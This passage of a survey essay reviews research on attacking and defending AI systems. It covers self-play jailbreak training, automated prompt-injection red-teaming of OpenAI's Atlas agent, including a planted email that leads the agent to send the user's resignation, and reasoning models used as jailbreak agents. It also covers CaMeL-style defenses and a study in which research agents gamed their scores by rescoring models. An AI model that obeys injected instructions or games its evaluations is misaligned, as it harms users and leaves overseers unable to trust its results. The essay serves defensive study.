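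The training also covered too few attacks. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so the researchers could run only a few rounds. Each attacker started from the previous one, which probably kept the attacks similar. Tseng and colleagues think a large and varied enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but researchers would need a way to find attacks with less compute.

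Some rounds also gave a misleading score. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attacker did poorly against the version of KataGo it was training to beat. Those versions looked more robust than the others, but the final attacker beat them too. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. An automated loop that ended as soon as the attacker's win rate fell could have stopped at round 5 and reported a success.

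### Language models that train against themselves

A language model can play both sides of a similar game. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained five small open-weight models this way. Each round works as follows:

1. The model plays the attacker. It receives a request from a list that is half harmful and half harmless, and rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognize, while a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
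2. The same model plays the defender and answers the rewritten request. Each role can reason in private before it writes, and the other role doesn't see that reasoning.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. The defender earns a reward for a harmless answer, and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The attacker gets the opposite rewards, plus one for keeping the original request's intent.
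5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely in both roles.

The harmless requests matter because a defender that faced only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game,

min over A of max over D of E[ r(a, d) ],

where A is the attacker's strategy, D is the defender's, a is a request, d is the response, and r is the judge's score, which is negative for a harmful response and zero for a plain refusal. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender's average score must be at least zero, because it could get zero by always refusing. No single request can score below that average, or the attacker would send that request every time. So the defender responds safely to every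 possible request.

"Safely" here means only that the judge approves, so the theorem doesn't protect against the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, as it was in Go. Wang and colleagues note that idealized self-play provably converges to an equilibrium that nobody can exploit, but the self-play used to train the Go program KataGo left it vulnerable to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

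The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models. The middle column is the fairest comparison because that version was trained similarly, but on a fixed set of attacks.

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| ASR on WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| ASR on HarmBench with added attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
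| ASR on DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better than training on fixed attacks against three of these four jailbreak sets, with a small increase in wrongly refused requests. The headline improvement of up to 95% is less impressive, because it matches the result for plain harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B. That model already refused nearly all of them, and self-play reduced the attack success rate from 6.3% to 0.3%.

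Training the defender alongside the attacker also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%. Self-play might therefore help with the lack of variety that limited the Go defenses.

All the tests in the table are static evaluations. Liu and colleagues also ran three attack programs, written by other researchers, that search for a jailbreak against the particular model being tested. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play reduced the success rate of PAIR from 21.8% to 10.8% and that of AutoDAN from 17.0% to 10.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-play may have helped less here because each side sent only one message in the game.

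These programs are a tougher test than a fixed list, and different judges scored the results, so the gains were not just a quirk of the judge used in training. But the researchers ran the programs themselves, and their main tests did not include the kind of attack that beat every defense in Go, in which a new attacker is trained against the finished model.

### Continuous hardening and rapid response

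Companies can keep training against new attacks after they release a product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the Atlas browser's agent, which can read web pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that looks for prompt injections. In a demonstration described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the agent read the inbox to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

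OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks, prioritizing those that still work. ITPro reports that the company calls this a "rapid response loop". According to TechInformed, OpenAI released a retrained model in December 2025 after its automated attacker found a new class of injection. *CoDeL*, a September 2026 paper, also proposes a "co-evolutionary" defense against prompt injection in agents.

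Rapid response is meant to limit how long each attack keeps working, on the assumption that some will get through. A developer with only a few examples of a new attack can ask a language model to write many variations, then train a filter on those. The Go experiments give some reason for optimism, since resisting a known attack took a small fraction of the compute needed to find a new one. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Go, in which the defender keeps updating while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

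This works only if the developer sees the attack. Someone who uses a jailbreak rarely and tells nobody may be able to keep using it for a long time. The filter also has to recognize variations that nobody thought to generate. KataGo's developer responded to each published attack within months, but new versions of the cyclic attack still worked.

### Agents that design defenses

In 2026 researchers began to let agents choose the defense themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that fixes safety failures in language models with little human help, and reported fewer failures on a type of jailbreak and on problems such as political bias. Mao and colleagues require their agent to explain why each attack works, and they used its explanations to write patches that remove the conditions the attacks depend on. The patches lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark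 by 41 percentage points, about 14 points more than the best general-purpose defense. This is good evidence that the agent had found real weaknesses, but finding out how many remain would require a new search for attacks on the patched agents.

The largest study is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from Anthropic and its fellowship program. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce in open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each one, four other agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this loop:

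1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has seen any results.
3. A monitoring model checks the code for rule-breaking, such as training on test data.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one data-center graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

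The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. For each benchmark, it is

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by solving only the easy benchmarks.

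| Behavior to reduce | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Obeying prompt injections | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistakes | 26% |

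The agents mostly built on published work, as they did in *Claudini*. To defend against jailbreaks, they combined ordinary safety training with a known way of editing the part of a model's internal activity that controls refusal. Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had scored the same model again hoping to get a better result by luck. None of the 39 was a winning method.

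### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten problems. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

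The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human participants couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 they had scored, which inflates its score. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% appears to be an average over all the researchers' ideas, while the 85% is for the agents' best methods.

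A second experiment compared 30 runs that began with a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. This is better evidence that the agents didn't need experts to suggest methods, since both groups could test and revise. People had still chosen the problems, built the benchmarks and written the rules.

### How hard the tests were

Chen and colleagues hid the test examples from the agents, along with one entire benchmark for each problem. The winning methods improved the score on all ten hidden benchmarks. For jailbreaks, the agents worked against three types of attack, and the hidden benchmark used a different type. Working with varied benchmarks seems to have been essential, because methods optimized on a single benchmark did not generalize.

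But Chen and colleagues themselves call these benchmarks static, and Meta-SecAlign also did well on a fixed list before adaptive attacks broke it.

The study's other main test came closer to an adaptive attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in an auditing program called Petri, invented new scenarios for each problem and talked to the model being tested for one, three or five turns. The agents' methods did better than the original models in almost every case. A newly invented scenario can expose a model that has only learned the style of a benchmark. But a few turns of conversation are a much weaker attack than the hundreds of attempts Nasr and colleagues allowed, and the main tests did not include an attacker optimized against each finished method.

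In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its safety training. After about 60 hours, its best method reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimizing Petri's score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

The defenses may also have made the models less useful. On both jailbreaks and prompt injection, the winning method lowered the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction by about 10 to 12 percentage points. With 200 prompts, a drop of that size could be chance, so the methods passed. The main experiments also set no separate limit on how often the model could refuse harmless requests, so a method could look safer against jailbreaks by increasing those refusals.

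No study published in 2026 appears to have had an agent design jailbreak defenses and then let independent attackers try to break them. The August study would be a convenient place to start because its code and its target models' weights are public. Panfilov and colleagues want every new defense to face automated attack research, and their loop for doing this needs that kind of access. If one run took two days, attacking all 152 jailbreak defenses the agents tried would take ten months, but attacking the best five would take ten days.

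## Do more compute and stronger models favor the attacker or the defender?

Automation lets attackers and defenders do far more work than they could by hand. If both sides double their effort, the outcome depends on which side gains more. Researchers have measured the gains from more training compute, more time for a model to reason before it answers, and more capable models on each side.

### Larger models and more adversarial training

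*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measures both attack and defense by the number of arithmetic operations each side used. Most of the experiments used language models retrained as classifiers, for example to separate spam from ordinary email. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so these experiments needed no judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion).

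Increasing a model's size alone made it more robust on some tasks but not on others. On movie reviews, the gradient attack GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model and found that the benefit of size also depended on the type of attack.

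Attackers got steadier returns. Howe and colleagues fitted the attack success rate p to the attacker's compute C with

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log C + b,

where a and b are constants for each model and task. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so every doubling of compute multiplies the odds by the same factor, 2ᵃ.

Adversarial training also worked well. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 new examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers had lost about eight percentage points.

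The researchers then asked how much compute A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent compute D on adversarial training. The relationship looks roughly like

A = c · Dˢ,

and s was below 1 at every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would make the attack only 10 times as expensive. When both sides double their compute, the attacker therefore gains.

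This exchange rate doesn't reflect that the attacker uses A compute on every email, while the defender uses D only once. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the model's original training compute lowered one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. That attack used 0.0001% of the original training compute per email, so the whole defense took as much compute as attacking ten emails. A poor exchange rate is tolerable against a spammer who needs thousands of successes, but much more worrying against an attacker who needs only one.

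These figures also overstate how well the defender does, because the researchers tested the models on the same kind of attack they had used in training. When they moved the attack text from the end of the email to the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. The exchange rate was worse for the defender when attacks were unfamiliar. KataGo similarly kept losing to new versions of the cyclic attack.

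Larger models shifted the balance toward the defender. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more compute, and attacking them took more compute for the same amount used on defense. Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues. That is possible, but it extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the scaling laws for image classifiers implied that achieving robustness through scale alone would take an impractical amount of compute.

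### Longer reasoning as a defense

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its developer can let it work for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra reasoning helps a model resist attacks. They used two of OpenAI's own early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not adversarially train them for the tasks.

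In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42. More reasoning lowered the success rate of both fixed attacks and a program that learned from up to 25 failed attempts, often to nearly zero. It also helped in most cases against a white-box attack that could alter the model's internal representation of the text, although a strong enough version still succeeded almost every time. When the researchers planted prompt injections in web pages, more reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings.

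Longer reasoning helped much less against requests for harmful help. At every level of reasoning, the attack program succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules, because the program reworded requests until a helpful answer no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy. They compare the model to a judge, who applies a clear law better with more time but can't repair a vague one. This is a reasonable defense of the model, but an attacker would still get some of the information they wanted.

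The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The attackers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, and the researchers replayed each prompt at the other four.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
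| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.1 to 3.9, assuming every attempt at a level had the same chance of success. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but the effect is much smaller than in the arithmetic tests, where rates were near zero.

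Attackers can also exploit how long a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to fool. But at most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive thinking. A company can monitor for unusually short or long reasoning, but it can't assume that more reasoning always makes a model harder to fool.

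Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning also made smaller open-weight reasoning models more robust, but only while the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training. Extra reasoning therefore seems to make earlier defenses more effective rather than replace them.

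A company that makes its model reason longer on every query also pays for the extra reasoning on all its harmless traffic, while an attacker pays only for his own attempts. Zaremba and colleagues suggest saving the highest levels of reasoning for high-stakes situations, which would reduce the company's cost.

### The gap between attacker and target

Automated attackers are language models, so they improve as language models do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used 22 open-weight models as attackers, after removing the safety training that would have made them refuse, and 29 models as targets. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with four attack methods and up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the result of the most successful method for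 each pair.

Capability here is the share of questions a model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Models with higher scores attacked more successfully, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. That fits the idea that these attacks work by persuasion, though a correlation can't prove it.

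For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If a is the attacker's exam score and t is the target's, the gap is

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t)),

and the median curve across targets is

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79.

The attacker's odds of success are 0.45 × r^1.73, where r is the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly divided by the target's. The table applies this formula to some possible pairs. Panfilov and colleagues assume an exam score of 89.8% for a human attacker.

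| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 62% | 13% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 89.8% (human) | 62% | 89% |
| 89.8% (human) | 89.8% | 31% |
| 89.8% (human) | 95% | 11% |
| 89.8% (human) | 99% | 0.7% |

The last three rows contain the paper's most striking prediction, that human red-teamers will become ineffective once models are well ahead of them. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the strongest attacker in the data scored about 62% on the exam and the human rows extrapolate far beyond that score. Near the top of the score range, a few badly written questions could also change the predicted rate severalfold.

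It is also questionable to treat a person as equivalent to a language model with the same exam score. The competitions showed that people can reuse a trick across requests, work for weeks and share what they find. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a person might try, and found that better methods let an attacker succeed against a more capable target.

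The first three rows are stronger evidence. The target stays the same while the attackers improve, and the attack success rate rises from 13% to 68% without anyone inventing a new method. The attacks on Gemini 4 Argon by Kurakin and colleagues fit this pattern, since only the strongest attacker succeeded.

### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested how well reasoning models jailbreak other models when given only general instructions. Four reasoning models each held conversations of up to ten turns with nine target models, trying to get help with 70 harmful requests. A panel of language models scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5.

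The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest harm score with at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target, not that a typical attack succeeded 97% of the time. Counted the same way, the success rates of individual attackers ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-R1 to 12.86% for Qwen3 235B. The rates against individual targets varied even more, from 90% against DeepSeek-V3 to 2.86% against Claude 4 Sonnet.

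Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to these attacks. When they repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as the attacker, only four of 900 replies received the highest score. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because the 900 replies covered only ten requests. If the four successes were all on different requests, the headline method of counting would give a success rate of 40%.

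Average harm scores allow a better comparison. They were 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3, which supports the claim. But Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged only 0.55, because it often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role with the target's. Reasoning probably helps an attacker, but it doesn't by itself make a model a strong one.

The researchers also tried a simple defense, adding a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking, only five of 900 attack messages then got a reply with the highest harm score. Nobody had adapted the attack to the reminder, so this result deserves the same caution as other promising results against unadapted attacks.

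### Does capability bring robustness?

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, though it had expected them to. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often they fell to attacks from a public competition to attack AI agents, run with Gray Swan. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), so a linear relationship with capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort companies put into building and testing their defenses.

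On its own, the weak correlation (R² = 0.097, or r of about 0.31) is modest evidence. If it came from 20 models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.66, which includes fairly strong correlations. The robustness measure is also an average over a curated set of attacks, and a model can do well on such a set because the attacks were developed on other models. AISI's figure covers only models released up to October 2025.

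Panfilov and colleagues seem to contradict AISI. In their data, a target's capability accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable it was. Several differences could explain this:

- They left four unusually robust models out of the fit.
- Their targets ranged from a model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and a wide range makes a relationship easier to see.
- Their attackers were mostly weaker than the best targets, while AISI's attackers were people. When the attacker is far ahead, their curve is nearly flat. It predicts that a person will succeed 98% of the time against a target that scores 40% on the exam and 82% of the time against one that scores 70%. Differences in safety training could easily hide a gap of that size.

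Greater capability may therefore protect a model against weaker attackers but do little against attackers who are still more capable than it is. If so, the two results are compatible.

The evidence that effort matters is stronger than the correlation. The extra protection that AISI found against biological misuse can't come from capability, because the same model was easier to jailbreak on other topics. The four models that Panfilov and colleagues left out also suggest that effort matters. They were early Llama models, three known for refusing too much and the fourth apparently adversarially trained, and later, more capable Llama models were easier to break. In an experiment, Howe and colleagues changed only the amount of adversarial training and saw attack success fall steeply.

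However, nobody has measured effort across companies, because developers rarely disclose how much they spend on safety training. More recent tests are consistent with AISI's explanation but don't prove it. FAR.AI's 2026 comparison found large differences between companies, but four models are too few to separate the effects of effort and capability.

AISI also points out that greater capability can make a system easier to attack. If a company upgrades its model but keeps an older, weaker filter, the model may understand messages that the filter can't.

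### What follows for developers

If greater capability helps attackers but doesn't protect targets, a chatbot that its developer leaves unchanged will become easier to attack whenever a better attacking model becomes available. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest existing products after each release of a much stronger open-weight model, and measure how well their own new models attack other models before releasing them.

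AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, which gives leading developers time to attack their own products with their newest models before outsiders have equally capable ones they can freely modify. But outsiders can sometimes use commercial models as attackers. Hagendorff and colleagues did so with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, and they want developers to train models not to jailbreak other models. Such training would also hinder defenders, since a model that refuses to attack can't help with red-teaming unless its developer keeps a separate version for that purpose.

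A company that runs its model as an online service has several other advantages that experiments on models alone tend to miss:

- It can keep the weights and the reasoning private. The attack programs in *Claudini* need the weights, and an attacker without them has to develop attacks on another model and hope they transfer.
- It sees everyone's traffic, including failed attempts, while an attacker sees only his own. Thousands of similar requests can look suspicious even if each one seems harmless.
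- It can ban accounts. Best-of-N can take up to 10,000 attempts per request. If the company closed each account after 20 suspicious attempts, the attacker would need up to 500 accounts for a single request.
- It can patch a weakness for all its users at once, which may make weeks of an attacker's work worthless.

These advantages limit how much of their compute attackers can use, which could make up for the defender needing more compute than the attacker. But they depend on the company noticing the attack. Bans also do little against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one.

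A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these advantages. Attackers can then practice on the model in private for as long as they like. They can also remove its refusals and use it to attack others.

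## Can a defense be made independent of future attacks?

Every robustness score discussed so far depends on which attacks somebody has tried. A certified defense instead comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A measured attack success rate gives only a lower bound on a defense's true weakness, W(d), whereas a proof gives an upper bound. An automated loop could therefore improve a certified score without the risk of a cleverer attacker later undoing the gain. Researchers have such proofs for small changes to images and for part of the prompt injection problem. For jailbreaks, theorists have mainly proved limits on what filters can do.

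### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any image classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g that comes with a guarantee. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times, has f label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

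The noise ε shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. To certify an image, a program does the following:

1. It labels 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label, A, as its guess.
2. It labels 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many of them get label A.
3. From this count, it works out p_A, a cautious estimate that the true probability of label A exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
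4. It sets p_B, the upper limit on the probability of any other label, to 1 − p_A.
5. If p_A is above one half, it returns label A and a certified radius. Otherwise, it abstains.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. No change to the image with an ℓ₂ size (the root of the summed squares) below R can alter g's label.

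Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly altered image largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that, in the worst case for any classifier, a change of size s lowers the probability of label A from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). In the example, the worst case is a drop from 99% to 91% for a change of size 0.5, and to 63% for a change of size 1. It reaches 50% at size 1.16, beyond which another label could be more probable than A.

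This argument assumes nothing about f, so a defense can't enlarge its radius by masking its gradients. But the guarantee is only that the label stays the same, and the label may already be wrong. Each certificate is also based on a random sample, so it has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. An attacker may also be able to make the classifier abstain.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least a chosen size. The table gives results on ImageNet.

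| Certified radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognize. These figures date from 2019, so they may not reflect today's limit.

A radius of 1.0 is small. It lets an attacker turn one pixel value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by only two-thirds of a step, whereas the usual test on CIFAR-10 allows 8 steps for every value.

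Certified accuracy is otherwise close to what an automated loop needs, since a program can compute it without an attacker. But at 110 seconds per image, the 500-image ImageNet test would take about 15 hours on one graphics processor. An agent could also cheat by repeatedly certifying the same image with fresh noise and keeping the largest radius, much as some of Chen and colleagues' agents did with their scores, so whoever runs the loop would have to set the number of attempts in advance. Even with a sound score, the objection would remain that few real attackers limit themselves to small pixel changes.

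### Why text has no certified radius of this kind

Smoothing is useful because two images that are close in pixel values almost always show the same thing. This isn't true of text, where adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence can change every word and keep the meaning. A developer could in principle certify a filter against changes of up to three words, but an attacker would reword the whole request.

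Even identical requests can call for different answers. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example of a question about how people break the encryption that banks use. A historian, a student of cryptography or a thief might ask it in the same words. Distance between texts can't separate these cases, because it is zero.

### Security by design with CaMeL

Prompt injection allows a different kind of guarantee, because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the agent by different routes. Software can keep the two apart without judging what either means. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built CaMeL on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

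*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group's messages and send him the time of a meeting. The first model, the planner, sees only this request. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the meeting time there. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and, to extract the address, gives the messages to the second model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores the value, and the planner never sees it.

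An instruction hidden in the messages may fool the second model, but that model can only return a wrong address. It can't add a step that deletes files, because the planner finished the program before any model read the messages. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. If the planner wrote several branches, untrusted text can still influence which one the agent takes, but it can't create a new one.

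A wrong address would still send Bob's message to a stranger, so CaMeL has a second layer. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, ordinary code that checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. A policy might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted message. This layer depends on someone having written good policies. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't stop jailbreaks.

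### The tasks CaMeL loses

The planner has to choose every step before it reads any untrusted text. It can't handle a request to do everything on an online to-do list, because the instructions are in that text. Ordinary tasks can also fail when a tool returns something unexpected, since the agent can't add a step to deal with it.

Estimates of the loss depend on the models and the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against an automated attacker that revised its injections according to what had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.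 This adaptive test was fairly mild, because the attacker had only six rounds for each target.

The loss seems to shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents work on together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

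The same experiments revealed a gap in the guarantee. In a team of agents, one agent may copy text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another. The second agent treats those instructions as a user's request, so its planner reads the attacker's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such team with an untrusted data source lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. The attacks did not adapt to the defenses, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defense, so the proof is stronger evidence for the remedy than the test results are.

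Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are a harder case, because the planner has to anticipate every screen that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that plans for these agents needed about 40 branches on average, compared with four on AgentDojo. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer it by showing it a misleading screen, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

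FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives up less flexibility. It also tracks where each value came from, but its planner chooses one action at a time. The paper reports a modest drop in completed tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes the more general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defenses rely on current language models.

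A guarantee for a design doesn't automatically cover the code that implements it. Garby, Gordon and Sands found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influences, so a value may keep its "trusted" tag even though an attacker affected it. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on an agent's shell commands, without the interpreter or the second model, and found no clear reduction in attack success, though the paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

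CaMeL would let an automated loop optimize a different number, the share of ordinary tasks completed. If the design secures control flow, no later attack can make that score misleading about control flow. Much of the work looks suitable for an agent. Foerster and colleagues put a lot of effort into better instructions for the planner, which improved its performance without weakening the guarantee, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. However, the agent must not be able to change the interpreter or the policies, because loosening them is an easy way to complete more tasks.

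Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that could also run inside such a loop. Before the agent acts, their program converts the plan into a finite set of states and tests it against rules about the whole sequence of actions, such as never disconnecting a computer without approval. If the plan breaks a rule, the program returns an example of the violation, which the planner uses to repair the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies how loops within a plan behave.

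### What the impossibility proofs assume

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the developer can't keep the attacker's words away from the model. The developer has to decide which requests to block instead, and several proofs concern the limits of such decisions.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. He released his proof in December 2025, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* has since published it, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

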